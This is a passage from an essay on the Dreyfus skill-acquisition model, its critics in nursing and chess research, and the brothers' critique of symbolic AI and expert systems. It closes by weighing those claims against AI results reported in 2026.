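Patricia Benner, a nursing researcher, applied the model to nursing in *From Novice to Expert* (1984), and her work made it influential in the field. She and her colleagues interviewed nurses in groups, observed them at work and took personal histories. They found that trainees who did not stay emotionally involved stopped improving and eventually burned out. They also collected cases of expert intuition, such as that of a nurse who knew a patient well and could tell from his color, his eyes and any trembling that his heart was about to stop, before the monitors showed a clear change.

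The psychologists Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy accepted that such intuition is real and credited Benner with taking emotion seriously, but in *Towards an alternative to Benner's theory of expert intuition in nursing* (2008) they found the evidence for stages weak. Benner's most extensive study assigned nurses to stages by years of experience and supervisors' judgments, neither of which reliably measures expertise. Research on nursing expertise also included very few experiments, unlike research on physicians. Without more experiments, it is hard to tell whether involvement made nurses better or whether nurses who were doing well found it easier to stay involved.

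Their more fundamental objection was that the same person can be fluent in one part of a field and hesitant in another. If a stage describes a person, this unevenness contradicts the model. If it describes only how someone handles a particular task, the model explains much less, and it makes little sense to ask how long a nurse takes to reach a stage.

Dreyfus later accepted the second reading. In *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) wrote that performers may move back and forth between stages depending on the situation. This answers the objection about uneven skill but gives up the idea that each person goes through the stages only once. The model still implies an order, since people should not be able to respond intuitively to a kind of situation before they can recognize it as a whole, but Benner's methods were not designed to test this.

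Gobet and Chassy also pointed out that much of what Benner's expert nurses do, such as giving the reasons for a procedure, depends on explicit knowledge. They asked how interviews could capture expertise if it is impossible to put into words. *From Novice to Mastery-II*, published by Educating Nurses, recommends first-person stories of how a nurse's clinical reasoning developed over time. A nurse can describe what stood out without being able to say why it did, so these stories are a reasonable way to find out what experts notice, though they cannot show how the experts came to notice it.

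The argument in nursing was partly about what should count as evidence. Paley's *Intuition and expertise* (1996) examined an exchange in which one writer, English, used cognitive psychology to criticize Benner and another, Darbyshire, dismissed the criticism as a "positivist" attack.

### Playing chess while adding numbers

Chess offers better measurements, because players have ratings and computers can check their moves. The brothers' own best-known test also used chess. They asked Julio Kaplan, an international master, to play a slightly weaker master-level opponent at five seconds a move while adding up, as fast as he could, numbers he heard at about one per second. The addition was meant to occupy the part of his mind that would otherwise analyze the position. According to Dreyfus, Kaplan "more than held his own" over a series of games.

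Kaplan's games suggest that a strong player can choose good moves with very little conscious analysis. They don't show how much adding numbers weakened his play, because that would require comparing his results with and without the task. Gobet and Chassy (2009), in *Expertise and Intuition*, complained that the published description omits this comparison, the exact difference in strength between the players, and any effect of the setting on the opponent. If Kaplan normally won eight games out of ten against this opponent and won six while adding, he would still have won most of the games despite playing much worse than usual.

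Larger experiments suggest that such interference does matter. Robbins and colleagues (1995) gave players tactical positions along with a second task that competed for general attention, and the quality of their moves fell substantially. A defender of the Dreyfus brothers could say that calculation would be expected to help in tactical positions. Gobet and Chassy replied that nearly every game between masters has moments when tactics are crucial.

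Studies of fast chess support both sides to some extent. Burns (2004) found a correlation of 0.9 between performance at about five seconds a move and ratings from ordinary games, where players have about three minutes a move. The two measures therefore shared 81% of their variance, and players who are better at slow chess are usually better at fast chess too. Whatever distinguishes strong players must therefore work mostly within seconds. But the correlation only reflects differences between players. If more time improved every player by the same amount, the correlation would be perfect even though thinking helped.

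Other studies found that players do get worse with less time, although grandmasters still play fairly well. In one experiment, a grandmaster showed impressive intuition by solving almost half of a set of chess problems within ten seconds, but did not solve the rest. A weak club player solved fewer than 5%.

Gobet and Chassy also disputed the idea that learners move from the abstract to the concrete. In physics, experts solve problems using deep, abstract principles, while novices attend to concrete details. This counts against the 1980 report, which said that people rely less on abstract principles as they become more skilled. It is less of a problem for the later versions, since a physicist might learn from long experience to see at a glance which principle applies.

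### Do experts calculate?

The brothers had never disputed that grandmasters look ahead, but they denied that this calculation accounts for the skill. In their 1979 report, they gave the number of move sequences a grandmaster considers as around 200, compared with three million for a chess program.

In a 1982 paper, Dreyfus argued that chess is a special case. A chess position is complete and objective, so an imagined future position means as much to a master as the one on the board. A nurse or a business manager cannot picture the future so exactly. This difference is a good reason not to assume that experts in other fields search as chess players do, but it also weakens Kaplan's games as evidence about nurses and managers.

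Gobet wrote that, in the Dreyfus brothers' theory, experts neither search nor think analytically. *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"* (Dreyfus and Rousse, 2018) calls this a caricature and quotes the 1982 passage in response. *Mind over Machine* describes a master who examines sequences of moves and judges the resulting positions intuitively. Its central claim about experts also begins with a condition, "When things are proceeding normally".

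In *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, Gobet (2018) found other passages in the same book, including the claim that an expert's deliberation "does not require calculative problem solving", and thought the book contradicted itself. He also cited de Groot's experiments, in which players thought aloud while choosing a move. At least one of the positions was quite normal, and several players said it resembled ones they knew, but they still searched.

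Gobet's original summary was too sweeping, since the book does give calculation a role. His example from de Groot is harder to answer. If experts deliberate in familiar positions when they have time, then they still need to think under normal conditions. One could reply that any position that makes an expert stop and think is not normal, but then no observation could contradict the claim. Gobet (2012) had concluded in an earlier commentary, *Concepts without intuition lose the game*, that chess expertise combines intuition with deliberate search, which fits the evidence better than intuition or search alone.

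Rousse and Dreyfus moved some way toward this view by distinguishing two kinds of deliberation. In a very unfamiliar situation, experts may have no sense of what matters and have to fall back on rules, as beginners do, which Rousse and Dreyfus called calculative deliberation. In perspectival deliberation, experts already have an intuitive view of the situation and try to improve on it, perhaps by imagining where two promising actions would lead or by attending to a detail that makes them uneasy.

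Rousse and Dreyfus's main example is the Mann Gulch fire in Montana in 1949. Wagner Dodge, the foreman of a firefighting crew, was leading his men uphill through tall grass with the flames gaining on them. He stopped, set fire to the grass ahead and told the men to lie down in the burned patch. They thought he had lost his mind and kept running. Dodge survived, but thirteen of the men died. Rousse and Dreyfus suggest that he had been vaguely aware of the grass as an obstacle and then, by concentrating on it, saw it as a means of escape. This reconstruction is plausible, but the story fits equally well with Dodge having reasoned out the idea from what he knew about fire.

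They also used the case to introduce their new version of mastery. Masters are dissatisfied with what normally works and are willing to perform worse for a while to find something better. Dick Fosbury, who won the Olympic high jump in 1968 by going over the bar backward, saw that deep foam mats had made it safe to land on one's back.

### "System 0"

None of this explains how experience produces intuition. Herbert Simon proposed that experts store thousands of familiar patterns, or chunks, in memory, each linked to a possible action. Gobet and Simon later added templates, which are larger patterns with slots for details that vary. In *System 0*, Dreyfus (2014) acknowledged that the first edition of *Mind over Machine* had offered an account similar to Simon's, except that the brothers insisted the brain matches whole situations. They revised the account in the 1988 edition after learning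 that a neural network could go from a situation to a response without looking up any stored example.

By 2014 Dreyfus thought neuroscience had found the system responsible for skill. Psychologists often distinguish fast, associative thinking (System 1) from slow reasoning (System 2). He added a System 0, procedural memory, which stores how to do things. People with amnesia can learn to read mirror-reversed text but forget that they practiced. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which affects the procedural system, can lose practiced skills while their memory for facts stays intact.

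He proposed that this system learns by something like temporal-difference learning, a method that the computer scientist Richard Sutton published in 1988. It has two parts. An actor chooses actions, and a critic estimates the total reward still to come from each state. If V is the critic's estimate and *r* is the reward received during a step, the error is

r + V(next state) − V(current state).

For example, a simulated baseball fielder might earn 1 for reaching the ball and 0 for missing it. If the critic estimates the value of the fielder's current position at 0.5 and, after a step to the left, estimates the new one at 0.7, the step went better than expected. No reward has arrived yet, so the error is the difference, 0.2. The program raises its estimate for the earlier position and becomes more likely to step left from there. After enough attempts, the errors average out to zero.

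V has the same role here as fₙ in Bellman's recursion. Dynamic programming computes those values from a known description of the problem, while this method learns them by trial and error, without a model of how a ball flies. In animals, the chemical dopamine seems to carry the reward signal. This gave Dreyfus a physical basis for his view that people must care about their successes and failures to learn from them. He added that emotion plays no part in performing a skill once someone has learned it.

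He also made a fair criticism of Simon's evidence, which was that the classic experiments by William Chase and Simon tested how well chess masters could reconstruct a position after seeing it for a few seconds, not how well they chose moves.

His own evidence has a similar gap. In the study closest to chess, people spent 15 weeks learning a simplified form of shogi, a Japanese board game. As they learned, brain areas associated with procedural memory became more active when they had to choose moves quickly. This shows that those areas take part, but it doesn't rule out a role for memory of facts and past games. Also, 15 weeks of a simplified game is a long way from mastery.

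The learning method also assumes a fixed perspective, in which the learner already knows what is relevant. A fielder who sees that a ball is out of reach must switch his attention to the wall and the runners. Dreyfus thought the brain must also learn these shifts in perspective, but wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had explained in detail how they work with the system that chooses actions.

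## What he argued about artificial intelligence, with Hubert and alone

The brothers' dispute with artificial intelligence had been partly about how people learn what is relevant from the start. Hubert began the dispute in the early 1960s, when he was a young philosopher at MIT. According to Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), Hubert's students told him that computers had made the theories of knowledge he taught obsolete, because Marvin Minsky's laboratory was on its way to building a machine that could know and perceive. Hubert started discussing computers with Stuart, who was then at RAND, and through this contact RAND hired Hubert as a consultant to evaluate the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. He wrote his assessment in 1964, and RAND released it the next year over Newell and Simon's objections.

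Hubert alone wrote that report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He argued that when people think, they stay vaguely aware of things at the edge of their attention, tell essential features from incidental ones, and tolerate ambiguity, and that programs did none of these. He divided intelligent activity into four types and thought that two of them required these abilities. Progress on those two, he argued, would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the brain.

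Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky, drafted an angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He complained that Hubert took the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm would work. He also objected that Hubert judged all possible computers by the small machines of the day without asking what one with a million times the capacity might do, which turned out to be a very good question. Papert's other main charge was that Hubert knew almost nothing about programming, which would not have applied to Stuart.

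### Symbolic AI and expert systems

Newell and Simon's approach, now called symbolic AI, tries to produce intelligence by applying explicit rules to symbols that stand for facts. It did well on logic and puzzles but badly on everyday understanding, such as following a children's story. In the 1970s some researchers turned to building expert systems for specialized fields, where a program might need much less common sense.

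An expert system applies textbook facts and rules of thumb that its builders get by interviewing human specialists. One well-known system, DENDRAL, worked out the structure of a chemical compound from mass spectrograph readings. Another, MYCIN, diagnosed blood infections. A rule in MYCIN might be that if the bacteria are in the blood and probably entered through the gut, there is some evidence for a particular organism. The program chained such rules, so that the conclusion of one could satisfy the condition of the next.

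Edward Feigenbaum, who developed DENDRAL, knew that specialists had trouble stating their rules. He compared them to people who once had to think about how to tie their shoes and now do it automatically. On this view, specialists still follow the rules, and a patient interviewer can recover them.

### The manager and the model

Dreyfus first published his case against this idea in his own field, operations research, where people build mathematical models of business decisions. *Formal Models vs. Human Situational Understanding* (Dreyfus, 1981) was a report addressed to his colleagues that became a journal article in 1982. The report used the version of the five stages that later appeared in *Mind over Machine*.

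He accepted models of well-defined problems, such as blending petroleum at the lowest cost. His subject was "unstructured" problems, such as whether to enter a new market, in which no fixed set of facts describes the situation, the options and the goal. He included even routine equipment replacement and spare-parts inventory, although he and Bellman had solved equipment replacement problems by dynamic programming in 1962. He thought a model was still worth using for these because it freed people for more important work, but he no longer believed it would make better decisions than a talented expert.

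His argument goes through the parts of a model. The modeler needs a list of state variables, so the expert has to say which facts matter. Experts do not normally do this, because they see what matters without listing it. If the model covers several future periods, the expert also has to say what would matter in situations that have not happened yet and that the model describes with a few numbers. Dreyfus compared this to asking experienced drivers how they would respond to a given speed, visibility and road surface. They react well on the road, but they cannot accurately work out their own reactions from such a description. Each demand pushes the expert back to an earlier stage:

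| What the modeler asks for | Stage of understanding in the model |
| --- | --- |
| Which facts matter now | Proficiency |
| Which facts would matter in imagined future situations | Competence |
| As many features and aspects as possible | Advanced beginner |
| Objective features only | Novice |

The probabilities and weights in a model cause similar trouble. Experience can teach someone to avoid Central Park at night without teaching them where the criminals and police are likely to be. Managers who assign weights to the factors in a decision have often already decided, and they choose weights that justify the result. Dreyfus concluded that models of unstructured problems imitate competent behavior at best, and that experts should not accept a model's conclusion when it contradicts their intuition.

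In part of the report, Dreyfus answers Ronald Howard, a leading decision analyst who had criticized an unpublished manuscript of his from 1977. Howard cited experiments in which people reasoned badly about probability, and he doubted that some magical change came over executives when they put on a three-piece suit. Dreyfus replied that the change was real but slow, and came after several dozen suits had worn out. As in 1980, he gave little weight to laboratory experiments, in this case ones with coins and poker chips.

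The weak point in Dreyfus's argument is his assumption that experienced managers decide better than beginners. He took this as an axiom and wrote that his conclusions would fail if it were false, but he admitted that luck and skill are hard to separate in business. There was already reason to doubt the assumption. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl had reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well. Dreyfus answered evidence of this kind by pointing to flaws in the studies, such as asking security analysts for precise forecasts they never make at work. That criticism is fair for some of the studies, but it leaves managers with no way to find out whether their confidence is justified.

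### The case against expert systems

While writing *Mind over Machine*, the brothers applied the argument to expert systems in a magazine article. *Mindless Machines* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1984) compared Feigenbaum to Socrates, who asked the prophet Euthyphro for the rule by which he recognized piety and got only examples. Feigenbaum had the same experience with specialists, who agreed with a proposed rule and then added that anyone who saw enough patients or rocks would find it was not true after all. He worried that knowledge might turn into "ten thousand special cases". The brothers thought it already consisted of special cases. In their view, experts who are asked for rules recite the ones they learned as beginners and no longer use. A computer can apply those rules faster and more accurately than a beginner, so the program beats beginners but not the experts who supplied the rules.

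They supported this with the records of several programs, though these vary a good deal as evidence:

- **Samuel's checkers program.** Arthur Samuel began it in 1947 with rules of thumb from strong players, and it learned how much weight to give each one by playing against itself. It once beat a state champion but later lost six games by mail. By Samuel's own account it could beat any amateur after 35 years of work, but it was no champion.
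- **Cray Blitz.** This program won the computer chess championship and then lost 4–0 to the international master David Levy in 1984. It relied mainly on searching enormous numbers of positions, so its defeat shows little about rules taken from experts.
- **Prospector.** Television news reported that it had discovered molybdenum, a metal, in Washington State. In fact its users had told it about a known deposit, and it correctly mapped the parts nobody had drilled. The brothers were right to correct the report, but this was not a comparison with geologists.
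- **Internist-I.** In a test on 19 patients with 43 confirmed diagnoses, this medical program missed 18, clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital missed 15, and a panel of experts missed 8.

The Internist-I result is the most useful, because the program and the doctors worked on the same cases. The experts clearly did better than the program, but it missed only three more diagnoses than the hospital's clinicians, who were not beginners.

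A test of MYCIN, published by Victor Yu and colleagues in 1979 as *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, is harder to reconcile with the brothers' claim that expert systems had all failed to outperform human experts. Eight specialists rated treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who or what had chosen them. They found 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, while the ratings for five Stanford faculty members ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%. Ten patients is a small sample, and choosing drugs from a prepared description is only part of a doctor's work, but a program built from specialists' rules had matched specialists at a real medical task.

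This is possible because the builders can test an expert's rules on cases, correct them and combine the knowledge of several people. The brothers showed why it is difficult to get expertise from an interview, but "never" was too strong.

The experts' silence is also hard to use as evidence about their minds, because people who follow unconscious rules and people who follow no rules would both have trouble answering Feigenbaum's questions. In his 1981 report, Dreyfus wrote that his practical conclusion did not depend on whether experts follow unconscious rules. Either way, they can't tell a modeler what they know. This is a sound point about interviews, but it does not apply to a program that learns from the experts' decisions without their explanations.

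John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, answered the brothers in *Reply to Dreyfus's* (McCarthy, 1986). He agreed that programs still lacked common sense but pointed out that this did not mean the problem was unsolvable. Researchers had posed it in the 1950s, and one of the main tools for it, a formal logic that lets a program withdraw conclusions when it learns more, had arrived only in the late 1970s. He added that people observe very little of what their brains do, so the feeling of recognizing something all at once does not show that the brain skips the intermediate steps, and that the brothers had not described how this recognition worked.

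### A mind or a brain

The brothers gave their fullest account of the alternatives in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, published in the journal *Daedalus* in the winter of 1988. The paper described two research programs that began in the 1950s, one that manipulated symbols and another that built neural networks, such as Rosenblatt's perceptron. Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) proved that single-layer networks could not do certain simple tasks efficiently, and most researchers took this to rule out larger networks too. The brothers thought symbolic AI had won too early, partly because Western philosophers since Plato had assumed that understanding something means having a theory of it.

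Much of this history came from Hubert's work on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Ludwig Wittgenstein, but the conclusion was close to what Stuart had written about managers. Children play with water and sand for years and learn how they behave in a vast number of cases. Researchers assumed that a compact theory must underlie this know-how and tried to write it down. The brothers suggested that there might be no such theory to find. A child does not need the physicist's laws of liquid motion to carry a full glass across a room.

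The brothers thought neural networks were more promising because nobody has to supply a theory. One could object that a trained network still contains a theory, since each unit responds to a set of input patterns that could be named. They replied that teaching the network one more example might change which patterns the unit responds to. The named features would then describe the network at one moment, rather than the basic elements of the subject.

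They doubted, however, that networks would generalize as people do. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 8 with 16, because each number is double the last. But 14 also works, because the gaps are then 2, 4 and 6. A network that answers 14 has generalized, but not in the way its designer wanted.

Even a tiny problem can allow millions of possible generalizations. Suppose a network has to answer yes or no to each of the 1,024 patterns that ten yes-or-no inputs can form. After it learns the right answers for 1,000 patterns, there are still 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, ways to answer the other 24, all of which fit the training examples.

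Designers dealt with this by building the network to produce only certain kinds of generalization. If a network can only multiply by a fixed number, it has to continue the sequence with 16. The brothers objected that this leaves the important part to the designer, because much of everyday intelligence consists of knowing which generalization suits the situation. A network restricted in advance can't find one that its designer excluded. They suggested that a network might need a brain like ours to share our sense of what is reasonable. To learn from its own experience, it would also need our desires and emotions and a humanlike body that could get hurt.

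Four years later they illustrated the problem with a story they called a legend. An army trained a network to spot tanks hidden among trees, and it did well even on photographs it had not seen. Then it failed completely on a new set. Someone noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

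Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, also proposed a remedy. Human experts see different cases but usually agree about what to do. The brothers thought this was because experts all start with similar lessons, which leave a mark on the brain even after experience has replaced the rules they were taught. A network might therefore need to learn a beginner's concepts first and train on cases afterward. The brothers saw no theoretical reason why this could not work in an isolated field such as chess, but they found no "ground for optimism" about general artificial intelligence in the twenty-first century.

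### Later statements

The brothers repeated their case against expert systems in a 1986 chapter, *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, which they revised around 1997. In the later version, they wrote that expert systems were "at best competent" and that nearly all the companies selling them had gone out of business. They expected researchers to give up trying to produce intelligence through rules and features by the end of the century. *Peripheral Vision* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 2005) argued again that rule-based systems could not capture expertise, including that of doctors.

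Dreyfus also gave a radio interview alone, undated but from after he became emeritus, titled *The Widely Touted Idea of Artificial Intelligence in Computers Is a Misconception*. The listing adds only a short biography, and the title is little evidence of what he thought of any particular system.

None of these works takes a position on catastrophic risk from AI. Around 1997 the brothers warned that institutions would stop trusting human judgment. Their example was a ballistics expert who has examined thousands of bullets and is certain that one came from a particular gun. A jury will not accept that, so the expert has to point to individual marks and cite rules, and courts come to prefer witnesses who are good at giving reasons. This is a real problem, but the expert could be certain and still be wrong, and a court needs some way to check.

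### The claims in 2026

The brothers' prediction about rules was largely correct. Nobody produced general intelligence by writing down common sense, and the leading systems of 2026 learn from examples. MYCIN is an exception to the claim that rules never match experts, but it covered a very small field.

They were also right that networks might master chess, but wrong about how. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied mostly on search. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by combining search with a neural network trained on games the program played against itself. AlphaZero was given the rules of chess but no strategy, and its network started with random connection strengths, so it did not need the beginner's concepts that the brothers had thought necessary. It learned by trial and error, much as Dreyfus later suggested people do.

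Mathematics is a harder test, because a proof can draw on any idea in the subject. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In December Anthropic published a proof, found by one of its models, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. In 1984 the brothers wrote that most expertise depends on human qualities that "can never be mimicked by a machine". As a claim about performance in mathematics, this is now false. The more careful claim of 1992 could still hold if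 mathematics is grouped with chess as a field where bodily needs matter little. The checking also shows a use for explicit rules that the brothers did not emphasize, since rule-following programs confirmed an argument that a learning system had found.

The evidence is also against their view that networks need a humanlike brain and body to generalize well. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether a system can work out what to do in unfamiliar, game-like environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that people could solve all the environments, while leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to the company's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The gap of about 30 points suggests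 that human design choices still matter, as the brothers would have expected. But even the lower score is far higher than their argument would lead one to expect from a system with no body or needs.

Their argument assumed that a designer must either rule out bad generalizations in advance or accept arbitrary ones. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that networks that classified new photographs well could also memorize random labels. The networks' design had therefore not ruled out bad generalizations. Something about the training and the data favored good ones, a possibility the brothers' argument had left out. Language models also learn from huge amounts of human writing, and one could count this as a kind of socialization, which the brothers had included among their requirements in 1992. That would support this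 part of their view, but not what they said about bodies.

The brothers still have the most support on judgment about what matters. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and other work. None met the standard it expects of employees on any task. Graded against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. This fits the Dreyfus model, in which seeing what is important separates proficient people from competent ones. The results don't show that the brothers were right about the cause, or that further training won't fix the problem. Their pessimism about general AI was meant to cover the whole century, and 26 years in, the remaining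 gap is much smaller than they expected.

These results don't settle how human experts think. A program can prove a theorem without going through anything like a mathematician's experience, and Papert made the same point about chess in 1968. Current models use learned connections instead of rules supplied by specialists, which is closer to the brothers' picture of an expert than to Feigenbaum's. But many write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which often improves their results.
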